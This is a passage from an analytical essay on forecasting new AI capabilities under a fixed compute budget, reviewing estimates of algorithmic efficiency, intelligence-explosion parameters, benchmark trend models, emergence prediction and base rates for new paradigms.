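Another dispute concerns mixture-of-experts models, which contain many sub-networks and use only a few for each token. Gundlach and colleagues took a constant gain of 2 times from the literature. Forethought points to two papers that report larger gains, 7 times at 10²² FLOP in one and 20 times at 10²⁰ FLOP in the other. Both report that the gain grows with compute. If these papers are right, scale-dependent methods account for even more of past progress, and a developer limited to 10¹⁸ FLOP may have gained less than a factor of 155.

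The choice of baseline can matter more than any of these corrections. In the first version of the paper, a series of modern mixture-of-experts transformers, each trained with more compute than the last but otherwise identical, grows 63% a year in efficiency when measured against LSTMs. That growth disappears when the baseline is an ordinary transformer, because the gain is then a constant factor of 2. A forecast made in December 2026 has a recent transformer as its baseline, so further gains over the LSTM are irrelevant. If compute is capped at 10²⁶ FLOP, the forecast depends on how much methods invented after the baseline will gain at that scale.

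### Rerunning innovations on a small GPT-2

In *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) tested individual methods on small versions of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, with about 50 and 110 million weights. They trained each model for 50,000 steps. They calculated a method's gain by dividing 50,000 by the number of steps the model using it needed to match the plain model's final loss. If that model never reached that loss, they compared how many steps the two models took to reach the method's best loss.

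| Method | Gain, smaller model | Gain, larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Layer normalisation | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary encoding of word order | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| FlashAttention (a faster way to run attention on a chip) | 1.06 | 1.00 |
| All three together | 3.48 | 1.80 |
| Multi-query attention (saves memory) | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention (each token looks at only some earlier tokens) | 0.52 | 0.96 |

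Sanderson and colleagues call the first three methods compute-independent because they help at both sizes, and the last two compute-dependent because they hurt the smaller model but hurt the larger one little or not at all. Two sizes are too few to establish a trend, and the labels don't fit the results well, since the combined gain of the "independent" methods fell by almost half when the model roughly doubled in size. The larger model's results also seem to contain an error. Sparse attention ended with a lower loss than the plain model, 3.418 against 3.542, so its gain should be above 1 by the study's definition. The same is true of multi-query attention. Correcting this would strengthen the case that these methods improve with scale.

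For larger methods, the team relied on published results, which suggested gains of 20 to 50 for the transformer and 7 to 11 for mixture-of-experts. Josephson, a member of the team, estimates in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (2025) that these methods account for perhaps 99% of the historical gain. Josephson still expects some progress on fixed hardware, because layer normalisation and similar methods take little compute to discover and work in small models.

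### Better data, and changes that aren't savings

In the Epoch AI essay, Ho compares GPT-2 with DeepSeek-V3, which was released almost six years later. If methods became 10 times as efficient each year, DeepSeek-V3's would be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2's, yet the two designs are fairly similar. Beren Millidge, a researcher Ho cites, argues that most of the improvement came from data. Developers have moved from raw web pages to heavily filtered, often synthetic text aimed at the tasks they care about, and they now spend billions of dollars a year on this data.

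Whether data can explain a given estimate depends on how the researchers measured progress. Ho's 2024 estimate used models' loss on standard texts, and as Byrnes points out, better training data does little to reduce that loss. Scale-dependent methods are therefore the better explanation for the eight-month halving. Better data can do more for benchmark scores, because training on text that resembles school-level exams directly helps models with those exams. Data is also the more natural explanation for progress over the past year or so, when, as Ho notes, capabilities rose without much growth in training compute. Unlike scale-dependent methods, however, better data may help less as scale increases. According to a paper that Forethought cites, filtering the training text helps small runs but hurts very large ones.

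Byrnes, who disclaims any expertise in training language models, sorts the improvements into five categories:

- **Core learning methods.** Apart from the transformer and the Chinchilla correction, Byrnes guesses at a gain of about 10 since 2018, or 30% a year.
- **Longer inputs.** Several changes to attention let models read much longer texts without running out of memory. Byrnes doesn't put a number on them.
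- **Optimisation for particular hardware.** This work saves time and money but hardly changes the FLOP count, and it has a ceiling, because no chip can run at more than 100% of its capacity.
- **Data.** This includes text written by paid experts and the outputs of larger models.
- **Changes that efficiency doesn't capture.** Examples are training on human feedback, long reasoning before an answer, handling images and sound, and using tools.

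A compute ceiling in FLOP excludes gains in the hardware category, and those gains may explain some of the highest estimates of progress. Dario Amodei of Anthropic guessed in 2025 that methods were improving about fourfold a year. Over seven years that would compound to about 16,000-fold, which Byrnes does not find credible. Byrnes suspects that the guess includes engineering that keeps larger clusters of chips as busy as smaller ones used to be. If so, multiplying the guess by the growth in compute counts the same improvement twice.

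The last category matters most for forecasts of new capabilities. A commenter on Byrnes's post objects that these changes can also be measured as efficiency, since a small model trained to reason can match a larger one that wasn't. That is true on benchmarks where the larger model scores reasonably well. But the same commenter says that such training made possible advanced mathematics and many-step tool use, both far out of reach for GPT-3 and GPT-4. Nobody knows how much compute the old method would need for those tasks, or whether any amount would be enough. An average over many benchmarks combines both kinds of task in one multiplier.

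### Two comparisons at the same or lower cost

Comparing gpt-oss-20b with GPT-3, which took about the same compute to train, gives a rate of improvement without a dataset of hundreds of models. Epoch AI fitted a curve of MMLU score against pre-training compute for OpenAI's non-reasoning models, then found how much compute the curve requires for gpt-oss-20b's score. It estimated that compute efficiency improved by a factor of 2 to 5 a year. Over five years, that compounds to a factor of between 32 and about 3,000. GPT-3 took 3 × 10²³ FLOP, so the older methods would have needed about 10²⁵ to 10²⁷ FLOP to match gpt-oss-20b's score. The comparison leaves out inference compute, including what gpt-oss-20b uses to reason before it answers.

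The programmer Andrej Karpathy's nanochat, a small open-source project, matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. Training GPT-2 in 2019 took 32 of Google's chips for a week and cost about $43,000. Training nanochat takes eight Nvidia H100 chips for three hours and costs $73, about 600 times less. Over seven years, that means the cost halved every nine months, close to the well-known figure of eight months. Byrnes suggests that the 600 might break down into factors of 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from core learning methods, 2.5 from hardware-specific optimisation and 8 from better data. Only the learning methods and the data reduce the number of operations. By these rough guesses, they reduce it by a factor of 40 together, or a halving every 16 months, so compute fell much less than cost.

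As with gpt-oss-20b, this is a saving and not a new capability, because nanochat only equals GPT-2.

### Scaling the new method down

The difference between fixed and growing compute is central to the dispute over a software intelligence explosion on existing chips. Many models of it turn on one number:

r = growth rate of algorithmic efficiency / growth rate of research effort

Each round of improvement speeds up the next if r is above 1, whereas the process gradually stops if r is below 1. Published estimates of r fall on both sides of 1. GovAI's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (October 2026) reports an intelligence explosion in 49% of simulations and attributes 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome to uncertainty about the rate of efficiency progress.

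Scale-dependent methods can inflate r, because past estimates count gains from later growth in compute as gains from the method. Davidson uses a made-up example to show how to correct for this. A company trains its best 2025 model with 10²⁵ FLOP and its best 2026 model, which uses new methods, with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The 2025 methods would have needed 10²⁶ FLOP to match the 2026 model, so the company reports a gain of 10²⁶ / (3 × 10²⁵), or about 3.3.

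To remove the effect of the larger budget, the company would also train a model with the 2026 methods on the old budget of 10²⁵ FLOP. The 2025 methods could match this weaker model with 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so the corrected gain is a factor of 2.5. This is also the right figure for a forecast with a compute ceiling, because both sets of methods get the same budget.

Davidson concludes that the correction is small and that scale-dependent methods are probably not much of an obstacle to an explosion. The correction in the LSTM comparison is huge because that comparison runs from 2017 to 2025, so the transformer's measured gain includes the effect of eight years of growth in compute. Davidson guesses that companies compare their methods every few months, in which case each new method's measured gain includes the effect of only a few months of growth.

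Whether the correction changes the prediction depends on how close r is to 1. Growth rates are logarithms, so lowering the growth factor from 3.3 to 2.5 lowers the growth rate, and r with it, by about 24%. An r of 2 would fall to about 1.5 and still imply an explosion, while an r of 1.2 would fall to 0.9 and no longer imply one.

The correction also covers only methods that researchers have already found. The transformer showed little advantage in the smallest runs, and Josephson argues that the pace of a takeoff depends on how easily AI systems can discover methods whose benefits appear only at scale. On a fixed stock of chips, they couldn't test anything at a larger scale than before. But Forethought allows that chips able to support runs of 10³² FLOP might open up many methods that nobody could have noticed at 10²⁷, so AI systems would have plenty left to find if an explosion started then.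 The available evidence can't settle this, because the largest experiments discussed here are tiny by 2026 standards.

### What a lower loss says about new abilities

Efficiency gains measured on loss are most useful for claims in the weak sense, where the old method was ruled out only because it needed too much compute. If an ability needs 10²⁸ FLOP with today's methods and the ceiling is 10²⁶, it should become possible once methods are 100 times more compute-efficient at that scale. This assumes that models with the same loss have the same abilities, which is roughly what effective compute means but is often false for particular skills.

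Loss is an average over every token, so a large change in a rare skill can barely affect it. Suppose one token in 10,000 depends on the skill, and a new method raises the model's probability for the right token there from 1% to 99%. The skill goes from almost absent to almost perfect, yet the average loss falls by only 0.0005, far less than the error in a typical fitted curve. An estimate based on loss would put the method's gain at almost exactly 1.

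An architecture that reaches a much lower loss can also lack an ability that an older one had. The transformer produced most of the measured gain of the past decade, and the older LSTM was hundreds of times less efficient at predicting text. But some setting of an LSTM's weights can solve the five-card shuffle problem at any length without writing out the steps, which no fixed-depth transformer can do if TC0 and NC1 differ.

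The usual rates are of very little use for forecasting the card games in the running example. A thousandfold gain in pre-training efficiency might make the fixed-weight baseline play a new game better on its first attempt, but it wouldn't help the baseline keep a skill without its notes. If Cortex is the baseline, the relevant rate is how quickly new methods reduce forgetting at a given budget, which none of these estimates measures.

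## How a forecast of a new capability is built

A forecaster needs more than an average rate of progress to predict when a particular ability will arrive. Some forecasters extend a trend in past scores. Others look for early signs of the ability in existing models. Still others argue that today's methods lack some ingredient and estimate when researchers will find it. These approaches can give very different answers about the same ability.

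### Extending a trend

METR, a research group that tests AI models, measures the time horizon of AI agents. An agent with a one-hour horizon completes about half the software tasks that take people an hour. From 2019 to 2025, the horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months, while developers' compute also grew exponentially.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, asked what would happen to this trend if compute grew more slowly. Their model has four quantities: the time horizon Y, training compute C, experimental compute E (which developers spend on trying out ideas), and a multiplier A for the quality of methods. It has two equations:

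Y = F(A × C)

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

In the first, the horizon depends only on effective compute. The second describes research. A larger λ means that extra experiments improve methods more, and a larger β means that good ideas become harder to find faster as methods improve. If g stands for the yearly growth rate of each quantity, the argument has three steps:

1. Horizon and compute both grew at steady rates. In this model, that requires F to be a power law, so g_Y = γ × (g_C + g_A), where γ is a constant.
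2. Dividing the second equation by A gives g_A ∝ E^λ / A^β. When experimental compute grows steadily, methods settle at the pace that keeps this ratio constant, which is g_A = (λ/β) × g_E.
3. If training and experimental compute both grow at rate g, then g_Y = γ × (1 + λ/β) × g.

Since γ, λ and β are constants, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the horizon. Whitfill and colleagues estimate γ at 0.454 and cite an estimate of 0.95 for λ/β. With those figures, the horizon doubles about every 7 months if compute quadruples each year, and about every 14 months if compute doubles each year.

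For a forecast with a fixed training budget, g_C is zero, but experimental compute can keep growing. If it still quadruples each year, the same figures give a horizon doubling time of about 14 months. If it stops growing too, the horizon's growth rate gradually falls to zero.

That last result depends on the model's assumption that compute is the only input to research, which rules out a software intelligence explosion. Adding human researchers as an input makes little difference, since halving compute growth then cuts horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. A large AI workforce could matter much more, but the model doesn't cover that case.

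Whitfill and colleagues tested the power law on two model families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members share a training method but differ in compute. On a logarithmic scale, horizon rose with compute in roughly a straight line over four orders of magnitude, though it flattened somewhat at the top. They consider this consistent with the power law but not decisive. Using OpenAI's own spending projections, in which growth slows from about 2028, they forecast a one-month horizon in 2033 instead of 2029. If the flattening is real, the delays are longer, and the one-week horizon arrives seven years late instead of two.

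Under this model, the horizon should double more slowly if compute growth halves. If the horizon still doubled every seven months for the next few years, either compute was not the main driver or something new had replaced it.

### Separating capability from compute

Time horizon covers only software tasks, and any single benchmark is useful for only a short time, because early models all score near zero and later ones all score near the top. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 38 benchmarks into one scale using this equation:

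score = σ(α × (capability − difficulty))

Here σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. Each model has one capability number. Each benchmark has a difficulty, which is the capability needed to score 50%, and a slope α, which determines how quickly scores rise around that point. Two models that were scored on different benchmarks can be compared through other models that were scored on both.

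Ho and colleagues fitted these numbers to 1,324 scores from 179 models, without using release dates or training compute. The estimated capabilities therefore don't depend on any assumption about what compute does. They brought in compute only afterwards, with a second equation:

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

The estimate of k, 0.168, is the average across three families of Llama models, with each family trained by one recipe at several sizes. At that value, ten times the compute adds about 0.39 to capability. Any capability that compute doesn't explain is attributed to b, the quality of the methods. Among leading models, b rose by about 0.3 a year, while total capability rose by 0.55 a year.

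GPT-4.5 scored 2.09 on this scale and GPT-5 scored 2.65, a gain of 0.56. If b is 0.3 a year, better methods alone would take about two years to produce the same gain on a fixed training budget. Because k differed between the Llama families, the plausible range for b is wide, from 0.1 to 0.5 a year, and the gain could take between one and almost six years.

### A skill with no earlier score

Neither trend can give a date for an ability that no model has shown yet. Suppose the best model has a capability of 2.6 and a new benchmark has a slope of 4. The model should score 0.4% if the benchmark's difficulty is 4, and 0.007% if it is 5. On a test with 100 tasks, it would most likely solve none in either case, so the result can't distinguish the two difficulties. But if capability rises by 0.3 a year, the best model would reach 50% in under five years at a difficulty of 4 and in eight years at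 a difficulty of 5. Ho and colleagues see this problem in their own data, and suspect they have overestimated the difficulty of the newest benchmarks because few models score well on them.

A single capability number also hides differences between skills. Claude models did better than the equation predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, and worse on GeoBench, which involves images. A new ability might depend on a skill that the overall number hardly measures.

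New methods can also break the trend. Ho and colleagues checked what their approach would have predicted in September 2024, a date they chose as the hardest case because the first reasoning models came out just after it. The forecast would have slightly underestimated the following year's progress, and every model that advanced the frontier after that date was a reasoning model. A slight miss in the hardest case is a fairly good result for overall capability. But a forecaster could not have used the trend to predict that the next gains would come from long reasoning, or which tasks it would make possible.

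### Fine-tuning as an early sign

On some tasks, models score no better than chance until they reach a certain quality, and then start to improve. Researchers call this emergence. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, tried to predict where it would happen using only models that were still guessing. They found that fine-tuning a model on a task makes the improvement start earlier, in weaker models, and that more fine-tuning data moves the starting point further. Their method works backwards from this:

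1. Take versions of a small model saved at different stages of pre-training, and record the pre-training loss L of each.
2. Fine-tune every version on the task with different numbers of examples, D, and record the scores.
3. Fit score = A × max(E(D) − L, 0) + B. The score stays at B until the loss falls below E(D), and then rises in a straight line.
4. Describe how the starting point moves with E(D) = k × (ln D)^a + c.
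5. Reduce D to the handful of examples that an ordinary prompt contains. E(D) is then the predicted loss at which a model will begin to do the task without fine-tuning.

Snell and colleagues fitted this to versions of a model with 3 billion weights and checked it against models with 7 and 13 billion. On all four benchmarks, the predicted loss was within 0.1 of the true one. They then removed the best versions of the small model to see how early the prediction would have worked. On MMLU, it worked with 4.3 times less training compute than was used for the first model to show the ability. The reduction was 3.9 times on school mathematics, 2.3 times on judging grammar and 1.9 times on common-sense questions. OpenAI has predicted scores for models with 1,000 times more training compute, but for abilities that models had already begun to show.

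The tolerance of 0.1 is also generous, because a small difference in loss can correspond to a large difference in model size. In a further test on difficult programming problems, all three Llama 2 models scored below 0.2%. The method predicted that the ability would begin to appear at a loss 0.15 lower than that of the largest model, which has 70 billion weights. Snell and colleagues estimated that reaching this loss would take a model of about 325 billion weights, with a range from 250 to 500 billion. They couldn't check the prediction because no such model existed.

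If compute is fixed, the lead has to come from better methods. Whitfill and colleagues estimate a 3.5-fold yearly gain from these, so a lead of 1.9 to 4.3 times corresponds to about 6 to 14 months. This assumes that a model with a new design has the same abilities as existing models at the same loss. Snell and colleagues tested only transformers that differed in size and amount of training text, and they warn that their result may not apply to other architectures or to distilled models. A differently built model that passed the predicted loss but still scored at chance would be evidence against using the method for this kind of forecast.

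The approach is also limited because it works only if a model improves at the task after fine-tuning, and that improvement shows that existing methods can already produce at least some of the ability. A clearer early sign therefore weakens the claim that no form of training would have enabled the old system to do the task.

### A forecast that has come due

In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) predicted scores on the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified. They compared six forecasting methods on 38 older models. The most accurate method used a model's release date to predict an overall capability score based on several benchmarks, then used that score to predict the result on the target benchmark. For new models, they used the second most accurate method because its data were easier to get. This method replaces the overall score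 with a model's Elo rating from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose the better of two answers. They fitted a straight line to predict leading models' Elo ratings from release date, and an S-curve to predict benchmark scores from Elo ratings.

The paper makes separate forecasts for two levels of elicitation. The low forecast assumes a simple agent with a command line, a Python shell and a file editor. The high forecast assumes the best publicly known setup. At the time, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of the problems with the simple agent and 62% with the best setup. For early 2026, the paper forecasts 54% or 55% with low elicitation and 85% or 87% with high, depending on the passage.

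There's AI For That's *SWE-bench Verified* lists the best announced results. The closest match to low elicitation is mini-SWE-agent, the bare command-line loop that SWE-bench's maintainers use to compare models. Wizwand's *Software Engineering on SWE-Bench Verified (SWE-Agent Metrics)* and Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) report scores with that agent.

| Forecast | Predicted | Actual |
|---|---|---|
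| Low elicitation, January 2026 | 54–55% | 77.8% (Claude Opus 4.5, listed in February) |
| High elicitation, January 2026 | 85–87% | 80.9% (Claude Opus 4.5, announced in November 2025) |
| High elicitation reaches 90% | March 2026 | 87.6% in April, at least 97% by September |
| Low elicitation reaches 90% | January 2028 | 97.0% by September 2026 |

The high forecast was only 4 to 6 points too high for January, and a model reached the predicted level about three months later. The low forecast was about 23 points too low, and it predicted 90% at least 16 months too late. Pimpale and colleagues had warned that reasoning models might make their forecasts too cautious. They had also expected a gap of about 30 points between the two setups, but for Claude Opus 4.5 it was only 3. Newer models could evidently do by themselves much of what older ones had needed an elaborate agent to do.

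Part of the surprise may come from the benchmark. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* described it as increasingly contaminated, meaning that problems or solutions had entered training data. Contamination is unlikely to explain everything, because scores also rose quickly on SWE-Bench Pro, which has longer tasks. They went from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, according to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise*. The setup still matters for some models on SWE-Bench Pro, where the Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* found that changing the agent shifted results by from 4% for GPT-5.4 to 25% for GPT-5.

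Neither forecast held compute fixed, because release date reflects both better methods and bigger training runs. Both forecasts concerned an ability that models already had to some degree, yet the low one was badly wrong within a year. This suggests that a forecast for an ability with no scores at all needs a much wider margin of error.

### Arguing from a missing ingredient

Some forecasters ignore current scores and start from the human brain, which can do things that AI can't. Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 1*, uses this to argue that a new kind of AI will need very little compute:

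1. People can found companies and invent new sciences without outside help. Language models can't, and Byrnes expects that they never will, because their power comes almost entirely from imitating human text.
2. The brain proves that some learning algorithm can. The cortex, its outer layer, consists of about 100 million similar units, and the design of the whole brain fits in a small genome, so the algorithm must be fairly simple.
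3. Nobody has discovered that algorithm yet. When someone does, today's curves of performance against compute will no longer apply, just as the LSTM's curve doesn't apply to transformers.
4. Byrnes's guess, based on views about what the brain computes, is that training such a system from scratch would take something like one gaming graphics card. That is 1,000 times less compute than developers used to train language models in 2022, or about 2 × 10²² FLOP if GPT-4 is the comparison.

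Byrnes thinks this will probably happen between 2030 and 2050, and that going from an unimpressive prototype to superintelligence would then take at most about 30 person-years of research.

The second step is the strongest, but it shows only that such an algorithm exists, not that researchers will find it soon or that the first version will need little compute. Byrnes states the compute figure in the essay without defending it there. Byrnes offers some indirect support for a sudden arrival in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. If language models have gained only about tenfold from better learning methods since the transformer, researchers may get close to the best version of an approach soon after discovering it.

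Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher who replied under the essay, expects a slower change. Researchers would first build an inefficient version of the new algorithm, combine it with language models and run it on a large cluster. Such a system would already be automating much of AI research more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming card. Greenblatt adds that a simple idea can take a long time to find. A 30-page guide could explain the core of modern language models, yet they took many years to develop. Greenblatt's objection is important for a forecast with a compute ceiling because the first system with the new ability might exceed that ceiling.

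Byrnes's first step would be refuted if a language model started a company and built it up to a billion dollars a year in revenue without human involvement, which is Byrnes's own example of something language models will never do. New discoveries by language models are weaker evidence against that step, because Byrnes thinks imitation has a natural ceiling at existing human knowledge. The claim about compute would look wrong if a brain-like system appeared but needed a large data centre for years. We would learn very little if no such system appeared before 2030, because Byrnes doubts that it will arrive that soon.

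### Reasoning from the difficulty of the task

Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, also starts from the brain but tries to put a probability on the result. He thinks extrapolating trends works well for tasks that AI can already do a little, but badly for tasks it can't do at all. As an example, he cites AI researcher Andrew Ng's 2016 table of what AI could and couldn't do, which didn't mention answering questions, programming or generating images.

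For any mental task that people can do, Erdil lists four things that should be enough to build an AI that does it:

- Running compute of 10¹⁵ FLOP a second, a common estimate for the brain.
- Training compute of 10²⁴ FLOP, which is that rate over the billion seconds or so that a person lives by age 30.
- As much training data as a person takes in over a lifetime.
- A learning algorithm that fits in well under 100 megabytes, because the genome is no larger, and that takes far less than 10⁴⁵ FLOP to find, because physical limits rule out evolution having used more.

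For most tasks, developers already have everything they need except the algorithm. Erdil assumes that the compute needed to find it is equally likely to fall in any tenfold range between the total used so far, probably 10²⁶ to 10³⁰ FLOP, and 10⁴⁵ FLOP. If that total grows 1,000-fold by the end of the decade, it will cover 3 of the 15 to 19 ranges, which gives a roughly 16 to 20% chance of finding the algorithm. Erdil halves this to allow for errors in the model and gets a 10% chance of human-level AI by 2030. He then argues that the real chance is significantly higher, because developers can make up for a worse algorithm with more compute. A compute ceiling limits how much they can do this, so it calls for a smaller upward adjustment.

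This method can give a probability for an ability that no AI has shown, but the result depends heavily on the upper limit. If evolution had needed at most 10³⁹ FLOP, spending would cover 3 of the 9 ranges above 10³⁰ FLOP, and the chance before halving would be 33%. The method also counts all the compute that developers spend as a search for new algorithms, although much of it goes into running and enlarging known ones.

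One missed date can't refute a 10% forecast, but other evidence could undermine Erdil's reasoning. If the brain turned out to perform 10²⁰ operations a second, the training estimate would rise to 10²⁹ FLOP, and the brain would no longer be evidence that such abilities are possible under a ceiling of 10²⁶ FLOP. Erdil also predicts that AI will reach human level first in tasks where data is plentiful and evolution gave people no great advantage, so scientific reasoning should come before skilled movement. Robots that matched people at physical work while AI still lagged far behind scientists would count against this prediction.

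### Three answers about the card games

In the running example, a released model must learn ten new card games and keep 90% of its improvement after testers delete its notes, by the end of 2027 and within 10²⁶ FLOP.

The trend models give no date for this capability. Time horizon measures the length of a task, not whether a model keeps a skill. A model with fixed weights would keep 0% however high it scored on the Rosetta Stone scale, so there is no rising curve to extend. General progress could even make the forecast less likely to come true, because a model that plays well on its first attempt has less room for the required 20-point gain.

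The early signs are more encouraging, since Cortex has already moved the benefit of notes into a model's weights. A forecaster could adapt Snell and colleagues' method by training successively better models to retain skills from varying numbers of other card games, then estimating when a model would retain skills without that training. Nobody has published such a test, and the known results come from small models with lessons that researchers prepared. Around 15% seems a fair probability given this evidence, but a forecaster could defend half or double that.

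In *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn* (2026), Byrnes argues that imitation can't teach an AI to keep learning, which supports a lower forecast. If this applies to the card games, only a new kind of AI could pass, and Byrnes doesn't expect one by 2027. Commenters disagree, and one cites a method from the company Sakana AI for instantly updating a language model from a document.

Erdil's calculation also gives a low chance. If cumulative compute grows about fourfold a year, 2027 covers roughly 0.6 of the 14 or so remaining orders of magnitude, which gives a chance of about 4%, or 2% after halving. The 2% is closer to a minimum than a best guess, because it is the chance of finding an algorithm as good as the brain's at everything, and remembering ten card games should take much less.

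Erdil estimates that a human brain uses about 10²⁴ FLOP by age 30, and people learn and remember card games with that much compute. A compute ceiling of 10²⁶ FLOP would therefore be more than enough for an equally efficient algorithm, but it could rule out a less efficient first version of the kind Greenblatt expects.

The early signs conflict with Byrnes's view most on whether language models can keep learning by changing their weights. A smaller experiment could test this before the deadline. Researchers could give a system like Cortex three new games in a row. If it still played the first game well after learning the third, the higher estimate would be more plausible. If learning each new game erased much of its skill at the previous one, and more compute or different training didn't help, the result would support Byrnes's view.

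## How often new methods have opened new capabilities

The 15% estimate for the card games came from looking at particular methods and their results. A forecaster can also start from a base rate, which is how often similar events have happened in the past. To get one, the forecaster counts the methods that opened new capabilities, works out how often they arrived, and adjusts for anything that has changed since. The hard part is deciding what to count, and defensible choices put the chance of another such method within three years anywhere from about 5% to 60%.

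### Nine years since the transformer

Some people argue that language models can never match human intelligence across the board, so AI that does must be far away because it needs a new paradigm. In Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander grants the premise and asks how long new paradigms usually take. Alexander lists six landmarks on the road to today's models:

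- 1950s: neural networks
- 1967: the multi-layer perceptron, which stacks artificial neurons in layers
- 2010: modern deep learning, which trains networks with many layers
- 2017: the transformer and the large language model
- 2022: reinforcement learning from human feedback, and chatbots
- 2024: chain of thought and heavier use of inference compute

The size of the advance still needed depends on how much of this list the future AI would keep. Yann LeCun, a sceptic of language models, thinks the first human-level AIs may still use deep learning, so on his view the missing advance is about as large as the transformer was.

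To put a date on it, Alexander uses Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something which has lasted a certain time will last about as long again. What has lasted here is the transformer's position as the latest advance of its size. It was nine years old in 2026, so the rule suggests nine more years. The probabilities follow from one assumption:

1. Let a be the time since the last advance and w the wait still to come, so the whole gap is a + w.
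2. Assume that today is a random moment in that gap. The share already over, a/(a + w), is then equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1.
3. The wait is longer than t exactly when that share is smaller than a/(a + t).
4. A number picked evenly between 0 and 1 is smaller than a/(a + t) with probability a/(a + t).

So P(wait longer than t) = a/(a + t). With a = 9 and t = 3, this is 9/12, or 75%, which leaves Alexander's 25% chance within three years. For an advance as large as deep learning, a is 16 and the chance reaches 25% after 16/3 years, which Alexander rounds to five. The same formula gives very different answers for other landmarks on the list:

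| An advance as large as | Years since then | Chance within three years |
|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 2 | 60% |
| Human feedback and chatbots | 4 | 43% |
| The transformer | 9 | 25% |
| Deep learning | 16 | 16% |
| The multi-layer perceptron | 59 | 5% |

"Nine more years" could also mean either a median or an average. Alexander treats it as a median. *Technosignatures longevity and Lindy's law* (2024), a paper on how long signs of alien technology might last, instead makes the average remaining life proportional to the current age. If the average wait equals the time already elapsed, a, the chance of waiting longer than t is (a/(a + t))², and the transformer's 25% becomes 44%. In Alexander's version, the average wait is infinite because the probability of very long waits falls too slowly.

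The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott used the same formula to predict how long all sorts of things would last, but the physicist Carlton Caves rejects the second step of the derivation. In *Predicting future duration from present age* (2008), Caves points out that the formula is true only as an average over observers at random moments who don't know how old the thing is. Once they know its age, they should use whatever they know about how long such things last and exclude any duration shorter than that age. Gott's formula leaves out that knowledge, so it gives a 90-year-old an even chance of living to 180.

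*Predicting Future Duration from Present Age*, an earlier paper by Caves, shows that the formula assumes the chance of the wait ending in a given year is 1/age, or about 11% at age nine and half that at age 18. A declining chance makes some sense for research, since a long wait suggests that the next idea is hard to find. But Alexander says that fields usually attract more researchers as ideas get harder to find, and that the two effects roughly cancel. That would keep the rate of advances about constant, which Lindy's law doesn't assume.

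### The same list at a constant rate

If landmarks arrive at random at a steady rate of r a year, the chance of at least one within t years is

P = 1 − exp(−r × t)

Alexander's list has four landmarks in the 16 years from 2010 to 2026, so the rate r is 0.25 per year and the chance of another within three years is 53%. Counting only deep learning and the transformer lowers the rate to 0.125 and the chance to 31%. Counting all six landmarks over about 76 years gives a chance of 21%.

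Starting a period in the year of a landmark also makes landmarks look more frequent than they are. Leaving out the opening landmark reduces the count of four to three, which lowers the 53% to 43%, and the count of two to one, which lowers the 31% to 17%.

The two formulas are closer than they look. Suppose the forecaster doesn't know r, gives every tenfold range of rates the same weight beforehand, and then sees n landmarks in a years. Averaging over the possible rates gives

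P(wait longer than t) = (a/(a + t))ⁿ

With n = 1 this is the Lindy formula, so the Lindy formula is a constant-rate forecast made from a single event. With four landmarks in 16 years, the chance of another within three years is 50% instead of 53%, and with two landmarks it is 29% instead of 31%. Reducing the count from four to two lowers the chance by more than 20 percentage points, compared with two or three points for changing the formula.

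None of these counts held compute fixed. GPT-3, the transformer that made many of the new abilities visible, took around 150,000 times as much training compute as a typical notable model of 2017. Alexander attributes most of the five years between the transformer and ChatGPT to scaling up, and expects the next paradigm to skip that delay because the data centres already exist. That would make new capabilities more likely under a compute ceiling close to current budgets, since a new method could be trained at full scale from the start. But Alexander also expects companies to avoid risking a new paradigm while language models still improve with scale, which would make a discovery at fixed compute less likely.

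Only two of the six landmarks come close to adding a new capability without additional training compute. Chain of thought probably added a real capability with little extra training compute. Human feedback also needed little, but much of its effect was to bring out abilities that the pre-trained model already had. At a rate of one or two landmarks in 16 years, the chance of one within three years is 17 to 31%, which seems a fairer starting point than 53%.

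### Sudden jumps in other technologies

AI has so few landmarks that some researchers have looked for them in other technologies. AI Impacts (2015), a research group that studies the future of AI, searched the histories of ships, bridges, explosives, telegraphs and other technologies for discontinuities, and updated the study until 2021. It measured each jump by how many years of progress at the previous rate it represented. If a speed record had been rising by 1 km/h a year and a new machine beat the expected record by 25 km/h, that would be a 25-year discontinuity.

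The study counted jumps equal to more than ten years of earlier progress, and classed those of more than a hundred years as large. Across 38 measures it found 88 jumps, of which 39 were large. Only 14 were both large and robust to small changes in how the researchers drew the trend, and they appeared in 12 of the 38 measures, or 32%. AI Impacts' *Cases of Discontinuous Technological Progress* (2014) lists among them the Pyramid of Djoser, the steamship Great Eastern and the first transatlantic telegraph, which equaled about 2,000 years of earlier progress in message speed.

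AI Impacts describes its 32% figure as a loose upper bound on the chance of a jump in a typical technology. It chose measures that looked likely to contain a jump, partly from suggestions it paid the public for. Many of the trends also span centuries, so the chance in any three-year period is far smaller. The size of a jump also depends on the curve used for the earlier trend. The Great Eastern was some 400 years ahead of an exponential trend in ship size, but only 11 or 13 years ahead of a hyperbolic one, which allows the growth rate itself to keep rising.

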